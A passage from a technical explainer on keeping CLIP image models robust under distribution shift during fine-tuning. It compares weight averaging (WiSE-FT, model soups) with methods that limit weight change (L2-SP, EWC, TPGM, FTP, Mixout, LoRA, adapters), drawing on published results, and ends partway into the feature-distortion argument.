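Combining models helps only if they make different mistakes. To check whether the zero-shot model and a linear probe do, Wortsman and colleagues counted the images on which the two disagreed and one of them was right. They found more such images than for two linear probes trained on different halves of ImageNet, both on ImageNet and under distribution shift.

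Models can make complementary errors even if they share no weights. Wortsman and colleagues also averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of an EfficientNet-B6, a convolutional network trained separately by other researchers. Compared with the EfficientNet alone, the combination raised average accuracy under shift from 62.3% to 75.9%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 86.2%. Because the two architectures differ, their weights could not be averaged, and both models had to be run. The benefit of WiSE-FT therefore seems to come largely from adding a robust model's predictions, which is possible within one network because the fine-tuned model started from the original weights.

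For the combination to work well, its prediction should also match the right model's when the two disagree. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence by the margin, the gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores. The linear probe had the larger average margin on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model had the larger one on shifted images. When the two disagreed on shifted images, the average's prediction matched the zero-shot model's more often than the probe's. The exception was ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

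#### Spreading the reliance on unreliable cues

Neither explanation covers images that the original and fine-tuned models both get wrong but the averaged model gets right. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, found many such images when they applied WiSE-FT to the ImageNet shifts. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the number of these images exceeded the averaged model's net gain in correct classifications over the better of the two models, so the averaged model must also have misclassified some images that the better model got right.

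Their explanation concerns spurious features, cues that go with a class in the training images but not everywhere. Suppose that in training, dogs are always black and indoors, cows are dotted and on grass, and camels are brown and on sand. One model learns to use shape and background, the other shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass:

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
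| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average correctly identifies the dog even though each model alone gets it wrong. Both models give "dog" a moderate score because of the animal's shape, while the misleading cues raise the score of a different wrong animal in each model. After averaging, "dog" therefore has the highest score.

In the mathematical version, Lin and colleagues assume that each spurious feature matches the true class with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes the value typical of a class picked at random. With three classes, it points to a wrong class with probability $2p/3$. If the two models weigh their cues as in the table and the cues vary independently, the averaged model fails only when both cues point to the same wrong class, with probability $2p^2/9$. At $p = 0.6$, each model alone would misclassify 40% of images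 and the averaged model 8%.

A common approach to robustness tries to make models ignore spurious features altogether. Lin and colleagues argue that it can be enough to use many such features, so that none has much influence. Heat maps of the image regions each model used support their assumption that zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP rely on different features. However, their calculation averages outputs rather than weights, and it assumes that features are independent, which is rarely true in real photographs.

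Lin and colleagues also suggest why averaging weights often works better under distribution shift than averaging outputs. In their simplified model, a network first selects features and then applies a linear classifier. Averaging the weights averages both parts, so each model's classifier also acts on the features the other model selected, whereas with output averaging each classifier acts only on its own model's features.

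The argument fails if one model is much more confident than the other. Tripling the second model's scores in the example gives 1.2 for dog and 1.8 for camel, so the average favours camel by 0.9 to 0.8. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP is highly overconfident on shifted images, while the original's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. They therefore fine-tuned with label smoothing, which replaces all-or-nothing training labels with softer ones, and MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Averaging the resulting model with the original raised mean accuracy across the five shifts by about 1.9 points over plain WiSE-FT.

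This finding is in tension with the claim that each model is more confident where it is right. It does not strictly contradict that claim, because Wortsman and colleagues compared the raw margins of classifiers on a frozen encoder, whereas overconfidence means confidence in excess of accuracy. But the improvement from reducing overconfidence suggests that after end-to-end fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model often overrides the original when it should not.

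### Averaging several fine-tuned models

Model soups extend weight averaging to more than two models. They average the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with different settings, such as learning rate or augmentation. A uniform soup includes every model equally, while a greedy soup adds a model only if doing so does not lower accuracy on held-out images. Either way, the result runs as one network, but training takes as much compute as all the separate runs combined.

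Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, use a formula from earlier work to explain when averaging $M$ models helps. If the models come from the same training procedure and differ only by chance, the expected error of their average under shift is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\right]$$

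plus a term that grows with the distance between the models' weights. Bias is the error of the procedure's average prediction, variance is how much individual models scatter around that prediction, and covariance is how far they scatter in the same direction. Averaging shrinks the variance term, but if all the models make the same mistakes, covariance equals variance and nothing is gained. Averaging never reduces the bias.

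If fine-tuning on ImageNet always pushes a model towards the same ImageNet-specific patterns, every model in a soup shares that bias, whereas WiSE-FT includes a model that has never been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The formula does not strictly apply to WiSE-FT, because its two models come from different procedures, but WiSE-FT should still correct mistakes that a soup cannot.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on one part of DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art, and tested it on the other three. Averaged over all four choices of training set, zero-shot CLIP scored 70.1%, a single fine-tuned model 61.5%, and a soup, which averages the weights of five fine-tuned models, 65.0%. The soup therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to fine-tuning. On ImageNet, the soup raised average accuracy over four distribution shifts from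 56.5% to 60.0%, just above the zero-shot model's 59.1%.

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, put the two methods side by side for CLIP's ViT-B/32:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4% | 48.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 75.9% | 44.2% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 76.6% | 52.4% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.6% |

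The soup was more accurate on ImageNet, and WiSE-FT was slightly more accurate under distribution shift. The soup had an advantage in this comparison, because some of the models averaged into it had been trained with strong augmentation and the WiSE-FT model had not. The two methods can also be combined. When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained on DomainNet's sketches, their soup scored 65.9% on the other domains, and averaging it with the original CLIP raised this to 75.7%.

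A cheaper alternative averages the weights from successive steps of a single training run. An exponential moving average updates a running copy $\mu$ of the weights after each step $t$:

$$\mu_t = \gamma\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_t$$

If a moving average of the weights with decay $\gamma$ starts at the original weights, it still contains a share $\gamma^T$ of them after $T$ steps. The rest is an average of the fine-tuned weights during training, so the result is the same as applying WiSE-FT to that average with $\alpha = 1-\gamma^T$. Over the roughly 25,000 steps that Wortsman and colleagues used for ViT-B/16, an equal mix would require $\gamma \approx 0.99997$. They found that varying $\gamma$ gave much the same trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift as varying $\alpha$ did. GMixout, the training method that Aminbeidokhti and colleagues propose,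 also keeps a moving average and pulls the weights towards it during training.

### Choosing α

For CLIP, choosing $\alpha$ precisely helps only a little. With ViT-L/14@336px, the best single value gave an average accuracy under shift of 77.4%, half a percentage point more than $\alpha = 0.5$. This gain overstates what a user could achieve, because Wortsman and colleagues picked the best value using the test results. A user could not find that value by validating on ImageNet either, since ImageNet accuracy peaked at an $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.7, while average accuracy under shift peaked at 0.35.

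The best $\alpha$ also depends on the amount of training data. With one labelled image per class, zero-shot CLIP was more accurate than a linear probe on average over seven datasets, and small values of $\alpha$ worked best. With more images, larger values did better.

A single $\alpha$ is a compromise if some incoming images resemble the training data and others do not. DaWin, a method that Oh and colleagues published in 2024, instead chooses $\alpha$ separately for each image, without further training. It compares the entropy of the two models' predictions, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one class, and gives more weight to the model with the lower entropy.

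This gives up part of WiSE-FT's appeal, because both models have to process the image before the method can choose $\alpha$, and the averaged network then has to process it again. Entropy also measures confidence rather than correctness. If fine-tuned CLIP is as overconfident on shifted images as Lin and colleagues found, a rule based on entropy may give it a large weight on the images where it is least reliable.

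### Accuracy rises while effective robustness falls

Averaging improves accuracy under shift, but it does not preserve all of the original model's effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* measured this for encoders trained on several datasets. For those trained on OpenAI's data or the public LAION collections, effective robustness fell gradually as $\alpha$ rose, even though the averaged models were often more accurate under shift than either the original or the fine-tuned model.

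The results for ViT-L/14@336px show how both can happen. The expected accuracy in this table comes from the line that *Interpreting CLIP* fitted to ordinary ImageNet models, $\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = 0.76\,\text{logit}(x) - 1.49$, where $x$ is ImageNet accuracy and $\beta(x)$ is average accuracy over the five shifts.

| α | ImageNet | Average under shift | Expected under shift | Effective robustness |
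|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 73.3% | 35.7% | 37.6 points |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 77.1% | 44.6% | 32.5 points |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 48.5% | 28.4 points |
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 74.1% | 48.9% | 25.2 points |
| 1 | 86.2% | 68.6% | 47.6% | 21.0 points |

Between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, accuracy under shift rises by 3.8 points, but an ordinary model with the same improvement on ImageNet would gain 8.9, so the lead shrinks. (The fine-tuned model's lead is still large here because the average includes test sets on which ordinary models do badly. On ImageNetV2 alone, where full fine-tuning removed the lead, the line fitted by Andreassen and colleagues gives the averaged model a lead of 1.8 points at $\alpha = 0.5$.)

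Compared with the fine-tuned model, WiSE-FT at $\alpha = 0.5$ improves both effective robustness and accuracy under shift, so it passes Taori and colleagues' test. Compared with the zero-shot model, it improves accuracy under shift but lowers effective robustness. The comparison with the fine-tuned model is usually the relevant one, because someone who needs high accuracy on the target task would not use the zero-shot model. Still, the fall in effective robustness counts against the stronger claim that averaging keeps everything that made the original model robust.

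The pattern is different for encoders with weak pretraining. *Interpreting CLIP* found that for encoders trained on two smaller collections, YFCC-15M and CC-12M, accuracy on ImageNet and under shift both rose all the way to $\alpha = 1$, while effective robustness peaked at 0.4. For example, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M raised its accuracy under shift from 18% zero-shot to 30%. Averaging the fine-tuned and original weights of such encoders gives lower accuracy than full fine-tuning.

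### Tasks on which zero-shot CLIP is weak

If averaging works by restoring what the original model learned, it should help less on tasks where that learning is of little use. A standard test case is iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from automatic cameras, whose test images come from camera locations that are not in the training set. Researchers usually score models on it with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species.

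Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found that WiSE-FT at $\alpha = 0.5$ did harm there. The fine-tuned model's score on new cameras fell from 36.4 to 31.1, and its score on familiar cameras from 46.5 to 38.6. Zero-shot CLIP had scored only 12.7 on the new cameras. On DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, the same method raised accuracy under shift from 62.4% to 75.2% for a model fine-tuned on sketches. (The paper calls the iWildCam metric macro F1 in one place and micro F1 in another, but its zero-shot scores are identical in both, so the figures are probably comparable.)

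Other experiments gave conflicting results. Wortsman and colleagues had reported that averaging raised the score on new cameras in iWildCam from 39.9 to 46.1, although their zero-shot model scored only 15.5. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested several methods on iWildCam with 1%, 10%, 20% and all of the training images. WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only one that improved robustness at every size. With all the images, it scored 4.8 points higher on new cameras than their baseline, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet without labels, while a model soup made from CLIP scored 4.8 points lower.

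Encoder size does not explain the disagreement, since Singh and colleagues and Aminbeidokhti and colleagues both used ViT-B/16. The class descriptions may matter. Wortsman and colleagues wrote descriptions for iWildCam, and Singh and colleagues followed their zero-shot set-up, whereas Aminbeidokhti and colleagues used the generic "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Better descriptions give a better starting classifier and so a better average. The training settings also differed, and Aminbeidokhti and colleagues reported only $\alpha = 0.5$. Giving the fine-tuned model a larger share of the average might have done less harm or even helped.

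A low zero-shot score is therefore not enough to rule out averaging. Averaging also helped on the satellite images, even though zero-shot CLIP was weak there. There is a clearer limit on Camelyon, a set of tissue images used for tumour detection. Zero-shot CLIP scored 51.6% on images from a new hospital, barely better than guessing between two classes. Singh and colleagues credit WiSE-FT with improving robustness on Camelyon at every training set size, but they used $\alpha = 1$, which by the usual definition is the fine-tuned model with none of the original mixed in.

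Averaging also needs a suitable original model. Singh and colleagues applied WiSE-FT to their ImageNet-pretrained transformer, which has no zero-shot classifier, so they had to start from a linear probe. With all the iWildCam images, the averaged model scored 5.9 points lower on new cameras than the baseline.

### Fine-tuning that averaging does not improve

The way a model was fine-tuned can also stop averaging from working. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with an extra task meant to stop it from learning to recognise objects by their backgrounds. They replaced parts of each training image, usually the main object, with patches from another image, and trained the encoder to give the altered image the same features as the original CLIP did. Without weight averaging, the resulting ViT-B/32 scored 77.5% on ImageNet and 53.1% under shift, slightly better on both than WiSE-FT.

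Averaging this model with the original CLIP brought little further benefit. Accuracy under shift rose only for values of $\alpha$ close to 1, and ImageNet accuracy fell. Xiao and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that their training may have moved the weights out of the low-error region that the original and most fine-tuned models share.

Their method trains the new model to reproduce the original's features, so another possible explanation is that the two models make more similar mistakes, which would leave averaging with less to correct. Testing a model with weights halfway between the two could help tell these explanations apart. Its accuracy should fall below the average of the two models' accuracies if the weights had left the shared region, but stay close to that average if the models only made similar mistakes.

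Xiao and colleagues combined the two methods in another way, by also training their model to match the outputs of a WiSE-FT model. This slightly improved accuracy both on ImageNet and under distribution shift. Because the approach transfers predictions instead of mixing weights, it works even if no low-error path connects the two models.

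## The case for limiting how far the weights move during training

WiSE-FT repairs the model after fine-tuning, whereas other researchers try to prevent the loss of robustness during training. They see this loss as a form of forgetting, in which training on ImageNet overwrites some of what the encoder learned from the web and the ordinary training objective does nothing to discourage it. If they are right, a model that stays close to the original during training should also stay robust. Some of their methods keep the weights close to the original, some the model's outputs, and some only certain parts of the network.

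### Penalties on change

The simplest method adds the squared distance from the original weights to the training loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \ell\big(f(x_i,\theta),\, y_i\big) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary fine-tuning, while a very large $\lambda$ barely lets the weights change. The method is called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". It differs from ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.

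L2-SP penalises a change in any weight equally, although some weights matter far more than others to what the model already knows. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), gives each weight its own importance $F_i$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

$F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities on the old task with respect to weight $i$. It is large when a small change in the weight would alter the old predictions a lot. If $F_i$ is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, moving the first by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving the second by 1. Estimating $F_i$ requires data from the old task, which is awkward for CLIP because OpenAI did not release the model's training data.

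Learning without forgetting, which Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem proposed in 2016, constrains the outputs instead. It runs the old model on the new task's images and penalises the new model for giving different answers:

$$\lambda \sum_i \text{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(x_i)\,\Vert\,p_{\theta}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probabilities on the old task, and KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty lets the weights move anywhere as long as these predictions change little. But it is computed only on images from the new task, so if those are all photographs, it doesn't directly constrain how the model treats sketches.

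There is little evidence on how EWC and learning without forgetting affect accuracy under natural shifts. *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (Tian, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compared them on a different problem, learning the 200 classes of ImageNet-R in ten successive groups. Final accuracy was 64.7% with EWC, 66.7% with a version of learning without forgetting and 76.1% with a plain L2 penalty. The model trained with EWC forgot slightly less than the one trained with the L2 penalty but learned the new groups less well.

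### From penalties to hard limits

A penalty discourages movement without ruling it out, because a large enough improvement on the training images can outweigh it. Projection methods set a limit for each layer $j$:

$$\min_{W} \sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i, W),\, y_i\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert W_j - W_j^{0}\rVert \le \gamma_j \ \text{ for every } j$$

$W_j^0$ holds the layer's original weights, and the radius $\gamma_j$ is the furthest it may move. Training takes an ordinary step, then pulls any layer that has gone too far back to the edge of its permitted region:

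$$\widetilde{W}_j = W_j^{0} + \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\gamma_j}{\lVert W_j - W_j^{0}\rVert}\right)\big(W_j - W_j^{0}\big)$$

A layer that has moved four units with a radius of one keeps a quarter of its change.

*Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil, 2020) compared penalties with projections on networks pretrained on ImageNet. A ResNet-101 fine-tuned to recognise aircraft reached 51.8% accuracy with neither, 60.2% with the L2 penalty and 69.6% with projection based on L2 distance. Projection beat the penalty on six of the seven datasets tested with this network. Results often improved further when distance was measured by the maximum absolute row sum (MARS), which is the largest sum of absolute changes in any row of a weight matrix.

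They also proved that the gap between training error and expected error has an upper bound that grows with the distance the weights may move. The bound is too loose to predict accuracy in practice, and they proved it only for test images from the same distribution as the training images. Their experiments also used test images from the training distribution, so the results support projection as a way to avoid overfitting but not yet as a way to stay robust under shift.

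### Learning a radius for each layer

Choosing the radii by hand is impractical. A ViT-B has 154 separate groups of parameters, and allowing just two possible radii for each would give more than $10^{45}$ combinations. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, proposed a method, TPGM, that learns the radii from held-out data. Each round has three steps:

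1. **Update the weights** on a batch of training images, ignoring the limits.
2. **Update the radii.** With the weights frozen, project them using the current radii, measure the loss on validation images, and adjust each $\gamma_j$ to reduce it.
3. **Project the weights** using the new radii.

The radii start close to zero, and TPGM increases a layer's radius only if letting its weights move further improves results on images not used to train them. If TPGM learned the radii from the training images, it would tend to increase them all, because larger radii nearly always lower the training loss.

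A linear model shows what the best limit depends on. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the fine-tuned change that survives projection, and $\epsilon$ the distance between the pretrained weights and the ideal ones. Tian and colleagues showed that the expected error is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon\,\tau + \big(\epsilon + \alpha\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert\big)\,\tau_\perp$$

where $\tau$ is the average size of the part of an input that lies in directions the training data covers, and $\tau_\perp$ the average size of the rest. Keeping more of the change lowers the first term and raises the second. If the pretrained weights are already nearly ideal, there is little to gain in the first term, so a tight limit is best.

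TPGM gave the layers nearest the input the smallest radii and later layers larger ones. This fits the common view that early layers detect general features, such as edges, that are useful for almost any task. With only a tenth of the training images, the radii were smaller throughout the network.

### A faster version

TPGM's extra loop over validation data nearly doubles the time per training step. Fast Trainable Projection (FTP) removes it by using the next training batch to judge the previous update. Let $\tilde{w}^{i}_{t-1}$ be row $i$ of a layer after the update at step $t-1$ but before projection, and $g_t^i$ the gradient for that row on batch $t$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's radius is then

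$$\nabla\gamma_t = \sum_i g_t^{i}\cdot\frac{\tilde{w}^{i}_{t-1}-w^{i}_0}{\lVert\tilde{w}^{i}_{t-1}-w^{i}_0\rVert_1}$$

A positive value means moving further from the original weights would raise the loss on the new batch, so FTP shrinks the radius. If the value is negative, FTP increases the radius. Training has to compute $g_t$ anyway, so the calculation adds little work. FTP then applies the new radius to the current weights instead of redoing the previous step, which is reasonable as long as the radii change slowly.

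On a CLIP ResNet-50, a step took 0.68 seconds with FTP, 1.07 with TPGM and 0.58 with ordinary fine-tuning. However, FTP's check on overfitting is weaker than TPGM's. After the first pass through the data, the network has already trained on every image in FTP's "new" batch, whereas TPGM's validation images never update the weights.

### Results on natural shifts

Both methods improved accuracy under distribution shift for a CLIP ViT-B fine-tuned on ImageNet. The ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A scores below are lower than in earlier tables because the models had to choose among all 1,000 classes instead of 200.

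| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | Average of the three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.7% | 56.8% | 45.5% | 30.6% | 44.3% |
| **TPGM experiments** | | | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.2% | 46.5% | 48.9% | 26.5% | 40.6% |
| L2 penalty | 84.1% | 46.6% | 48.5% | 26.2% | 40.4% |
| TPGM | 84.2% | 57.2% | 54.4% | 34.3% | 48.6% |
| **FTP experiments** | | | | | |
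| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.7% | 43.1% | 45.5% | 21.4% | 36.7% |
| L2 penalty | 83.4% | 43.9% | 46.6% | 20.6% | 37.0% |
| FTP | 84.2% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 26.5% | 41.3% |

TPGM gained eight points under shift without losing accuracy on ImageNet. But in this experiment Tian and colleagues projected the weights only once, after fine-tuning had finished. A single projection at the end is a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights, with a separate mixing coefficient for each layer. TPGM's best result on CLIP therefore comes from a refinement of WiSE-FT and is little evidence for limiting the weights during training. The refinement's advantage over WiSE-FT is also modest. When Tian and colleagues tightened TPGM's radii until its ImageNet accuracy was close to that of WiSE-FT (82.4% against 82.1%), its average accuracy under shift was 51.4%, against 50.7% for WiSE-FT.

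FTP projects the weights after every step, so it is the better test of the idea. It scored 4.7 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning but three points lower than the zero-shot model, with most of the shortfall on ImageNet-R. Averaging the FTP model and the ordinary fine-tuned model each with the original, using the best mixing coefficient for each, raised both to about 50% on the three shifts. The averaged FTP model was 1.7 points more accurate on ImageNet than the other averaged model.

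Limits during training have a clearer advantage where averaging fails. Accuracy collapses when one averages a fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50 with the original, so WiSE-FT is no use for that encoder. After fine-tuning it on DomainNet's photographs, the TPGM and FTP teams tested it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art:

| Method | Photographs | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.9% | 34.2% |
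| L2 penalty | 82.1% | 38.3% |
| Projection, one radius for all layers | 77.2% | 28.2% |
| TPGM | 83.6% | 39.7% |
| FTP | 84.2% | 39.9% |

Here TPGM projected at every step. The plain penalty achieved most of the same gain, although it had not improved the ViT-B on ImageNet. Tian and colleagues suspect the penalty does not suit the training recipe they used for transformers. It may also have been too weak, since the penalised model was almost as accurate as the ordinary one on every test set.

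### Random masks and a moving anchor

Mixout pulls the model towards its original weights by chance. At each training step it resets a random selection of weights to their pretrained values, each with probability $p$, and updates only the others. With a random mask $M$ that is 0 for the reset weights and 1 for the rest, the network runs with

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{1-p}\,M\odot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

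where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Dividing by $1-p$ keeps the average of $\tilde\theta$ equal to $\theta$. For small changes, the expected loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \frac{p}{2(1-p)}\sum_i H_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

where $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to weight $i$. Mixout therefore behaves like a distance penalty that, as in EWC, weighs most heavily on sensitive weights. The difference is that Mixout measures sensitivity on the new task. The penalty also rises steeply with $p$: its multiplier $p/(1-p)$ is 1 at $p=0.5$ and 9 at $p=0.9$.

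Mixout's pull towards the original weights did not reliably improve CLIP's performance under distribution shift. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found that Mixout raised average accuracy under shift on DomainNet from 61.5% to 67.3%, but lowered the average on the ImageNet shifts from 56.5% to 54.4% and the score on new iWildCam cameras from 36.4 to 32.9.

They explain this with the formula they also applied to model soups, whose terms are bias, variance, covariance and distance between weights ("locality"). They treat the network under each mask as one member of an ensemble. Mixout draws a new mask at every step, so successive members have little time to diverge, which keeps covariance high. Raising $p$ makes the masks overlap less, but it also pulls the network more strongly towards the original weights, which adds bias if those weights suit the task poorly.

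GMixout makes two changes to address this. It keeps each mask for $k$ steps, so that the members can diverge, and it replaces the fixed anchor $\theta_0$ with a moving average. After the $i$-th mask, the new anchor is

$$\Phi_i = \lambda\,\Phi_{i-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ holds the weights trained under that mask. The default $\lambda$ is 0.5, and $\lambda = 1$ with $k = 1$ gives Mixout again. The anchor starts at the original weights but follows the model as it adapts.

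On DomainNet, GMixout averaged 72.6%, above the zero-shot model's 70.1%, and on new iWildCam cameras it scored 38.4. With sketches as the training set, GMixout scored 75.3% on the other domains, Mixout scored 69.8%, and a version with the moving anchor but no masks scored 68.3%, which shows that both the masks and the moving anchor matter. These results fit the ensemble argument but don't prove it, because the formula assumes separate training runs and GMixout's members are stages of a single run.

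GMixout's advantage was smaller on ImageNet. It averaged 60.7% over four shifts, compared with 59.1% for the zero-shot model. The gain came entirely from ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, while GMixout lost 4.8 points on ImageNet-R and 4.4 on ImageNet-A. A simpler method, which trains only a fixed random tenth of the weights, averaged 60.5%.

### Limiting which parts can change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the directions in which a layer can move. It freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

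$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d}$$

The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$, so the correction can act on only $r$ independent directions of the layer's input, though it can be arbitrarily large along them. With $r=64$, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained 8.7 million parameters of a ViT-B/16 instead of 85.5 million. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on ImageNet (83.7%) and raised average accuracy under shift from 56.5% to 59.9%. LoRA's designers wanted to save memory, so this robustness is a side effect.

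Adapters leave the original layers alone and insert small trainable modules between them. In *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues developed a version for CLIP called R-Adapter. It places a matrix after each attention and feed-forward block in both the image and the text encoder, and adds the matrix's output to the block's own output $X$:

$$h(X) = XW_{\text{adp}} + X$$

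Because the adapter is linear, it can be merged into the preceding layer after training and adds no computation when the model is in use.

Freezing the original weights in this way was not enough. On a ViT-B/32, the basic adapters reached 77.5% on ImageNet but only 47.7% on average over the five shifts, one point below the zero-shot model. Kim and colleagues tested three additions. Randomly switching adapters off during training raised the average by 1.9 points, while keeping a moving average of their weights added 0.1. Multiplying the adapters by $\alpha = 0.5$ after training added 5.8 points, at a cost of one point on ImageNet. The merged layer is then

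$$W_{\text{org}}(\alpha W_{\text{adp}} + I) = (1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{org}} + \alpha\,W_{\text{org}}(W_{\text{adp}}+I)$$

which is WiSE-FT applied to that layer. As with TPGM, most of the gain came from moving the model back towards the original after training.

The full R-Adapter, which also uses a modified contrastive loss, scored 82.0% on ImageNet and 64.8% under distribution shift with a ViT-B/16. WiSE-FT scored 81.7% and 63.0%.

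### Does distance predict robustness?

The FTP paper gives a mathematical reason to expect that limiting how far the weights move helps preserve robustness. Suppose a unit change in the input changes the original model's features by at most $L_0$, and changes the difference between the fine-tuned and original features by at most $L_d$. The fine-tuned features can then change by at most $L_0 + L_d$. For a single linear layer, projection with radius $L_d$ guarantees the bound on the difference, so it stops fine-tuning from making the layer much more sensitive to small changes. The guarantee applies more naturally to a photograph with added noise than to a sketch, which has no original photograph to compare it with.

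In a deeper network, the distance between weights is a poor measure of the difference in behaviour. In the toy network $f(x) = abx$ with weights $(a, b) = (1, 1)$, moving the weights to $(2, 0.5)$ covers a distance of 1.12 and leaves every output unchanged, while moving them to $(0, 1)$ covers a distance of 1 and makes every output zero. The CLIP ResNet-50 is a real example, since a model halfway back to the original weights is closer to them than the fine-tuned model is, but far less accurate.

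Very tight limits also cost accuracy on the task without buying robustness. Linear probing does not move the encoder at all, but in Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' experiments it scored 6.7 points below full fine-tuning on ImageNet and exactly the same under shift. In the TPGM experiments, training only the encoder's bias terms (the constants each layer adds to its output) cost 6.2 points on ImageNet and gained 0.8 under shift. Kim and colleagues varied the rank of their adapters on a ViT-B/32:

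| Rank of adapter | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.5% | 51.7% |
| 16 | 74.5% | 52.5% |
| 128 | 76.7% | 53.7% |
| Full | 77.7% | 54.3% |

Giving the weights more freedom to change improved both scores. Even with only 16 training images per class, full-rank adapters did better under shift than rank-1 adapters. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar pattern across seven fine-tuning strategies, with accuracy under shift highest for full fine-tuning (73%) and lowest for linear probing (61%). But these are peak values, so they leave out any decline later in training.

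Forgetting less does not guarantee more robustness either. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also tested their ImageNet models on five unrelated tasks, such as recognising flowers and food. LoRA kept the most accuracy (71.4%, against 75.4% for zero-shot CLIP), followed by GMixout (69.7%) and the model with a random tenth of its weights trained (67.7%). But LoRA was the least accurate of the three under the ImageNet shifts.

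Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, argue that a penalty should compare the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models on unfamiliar images. Earlier penalties designed for CLIP matched the original model's features on the training images, or its similarity scores for random texts. They found that such methods worked on some CLIP architectures and failed on others. They also changed CLIP's weights in random directions, and found that limiting the change in outputs preserved accuracy under distribution shift more consistently than limiting the change in weights or features. This experiment is only indirect evidence, because random changes may not resemble those made by fine-tuning.

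Yuan and colleagues' method randomly alters the training images, for example by changing colours or shapes, and penalises differences between the old and new models' outputs on the altered images. This is similar to learning without forgetting, but uses a wider range of images. A second penalty discourages the new model from changing its answer when an image is altered. Yuan and colleagues report that, on all four CLIP encoders they tried, the combination gave higher ImageNet accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning and higher accuracy under shift than the zero-shot model. The protection should depend on how closely the random alterations resemble the shifts the model later encounters.

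## The case for training the classifier head first

Another explanation for the lost robustness is that the final layer, the classifier or "head", often starts fine-tuning with random weights. Its predictions are then close to random, so the first training steps adjust the encoder to suit a bad head. The head soon improves, but by then the encoder's features have changed more for images like the training data than for others. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) called this feature distortion in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They proposed training the head first, with the encoder frozen, and only then training both.

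### How a poor head distorts good features

They analysed the simplest network that has both an encoder and a head:

$$f(x) = v^{\top}Bx$$

The matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ with $d$ entries into $k$ features, and the head $v$ combines the features into one number. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the correct outputs, training minimises the squared error $\lVert XB^{\top}v - Y\rVert^2$. The gradient with respect to the encoder is

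$$\nabla_B \widehat{L} = 2v\,(XB^{\top}v - Y)^{\top}X$$

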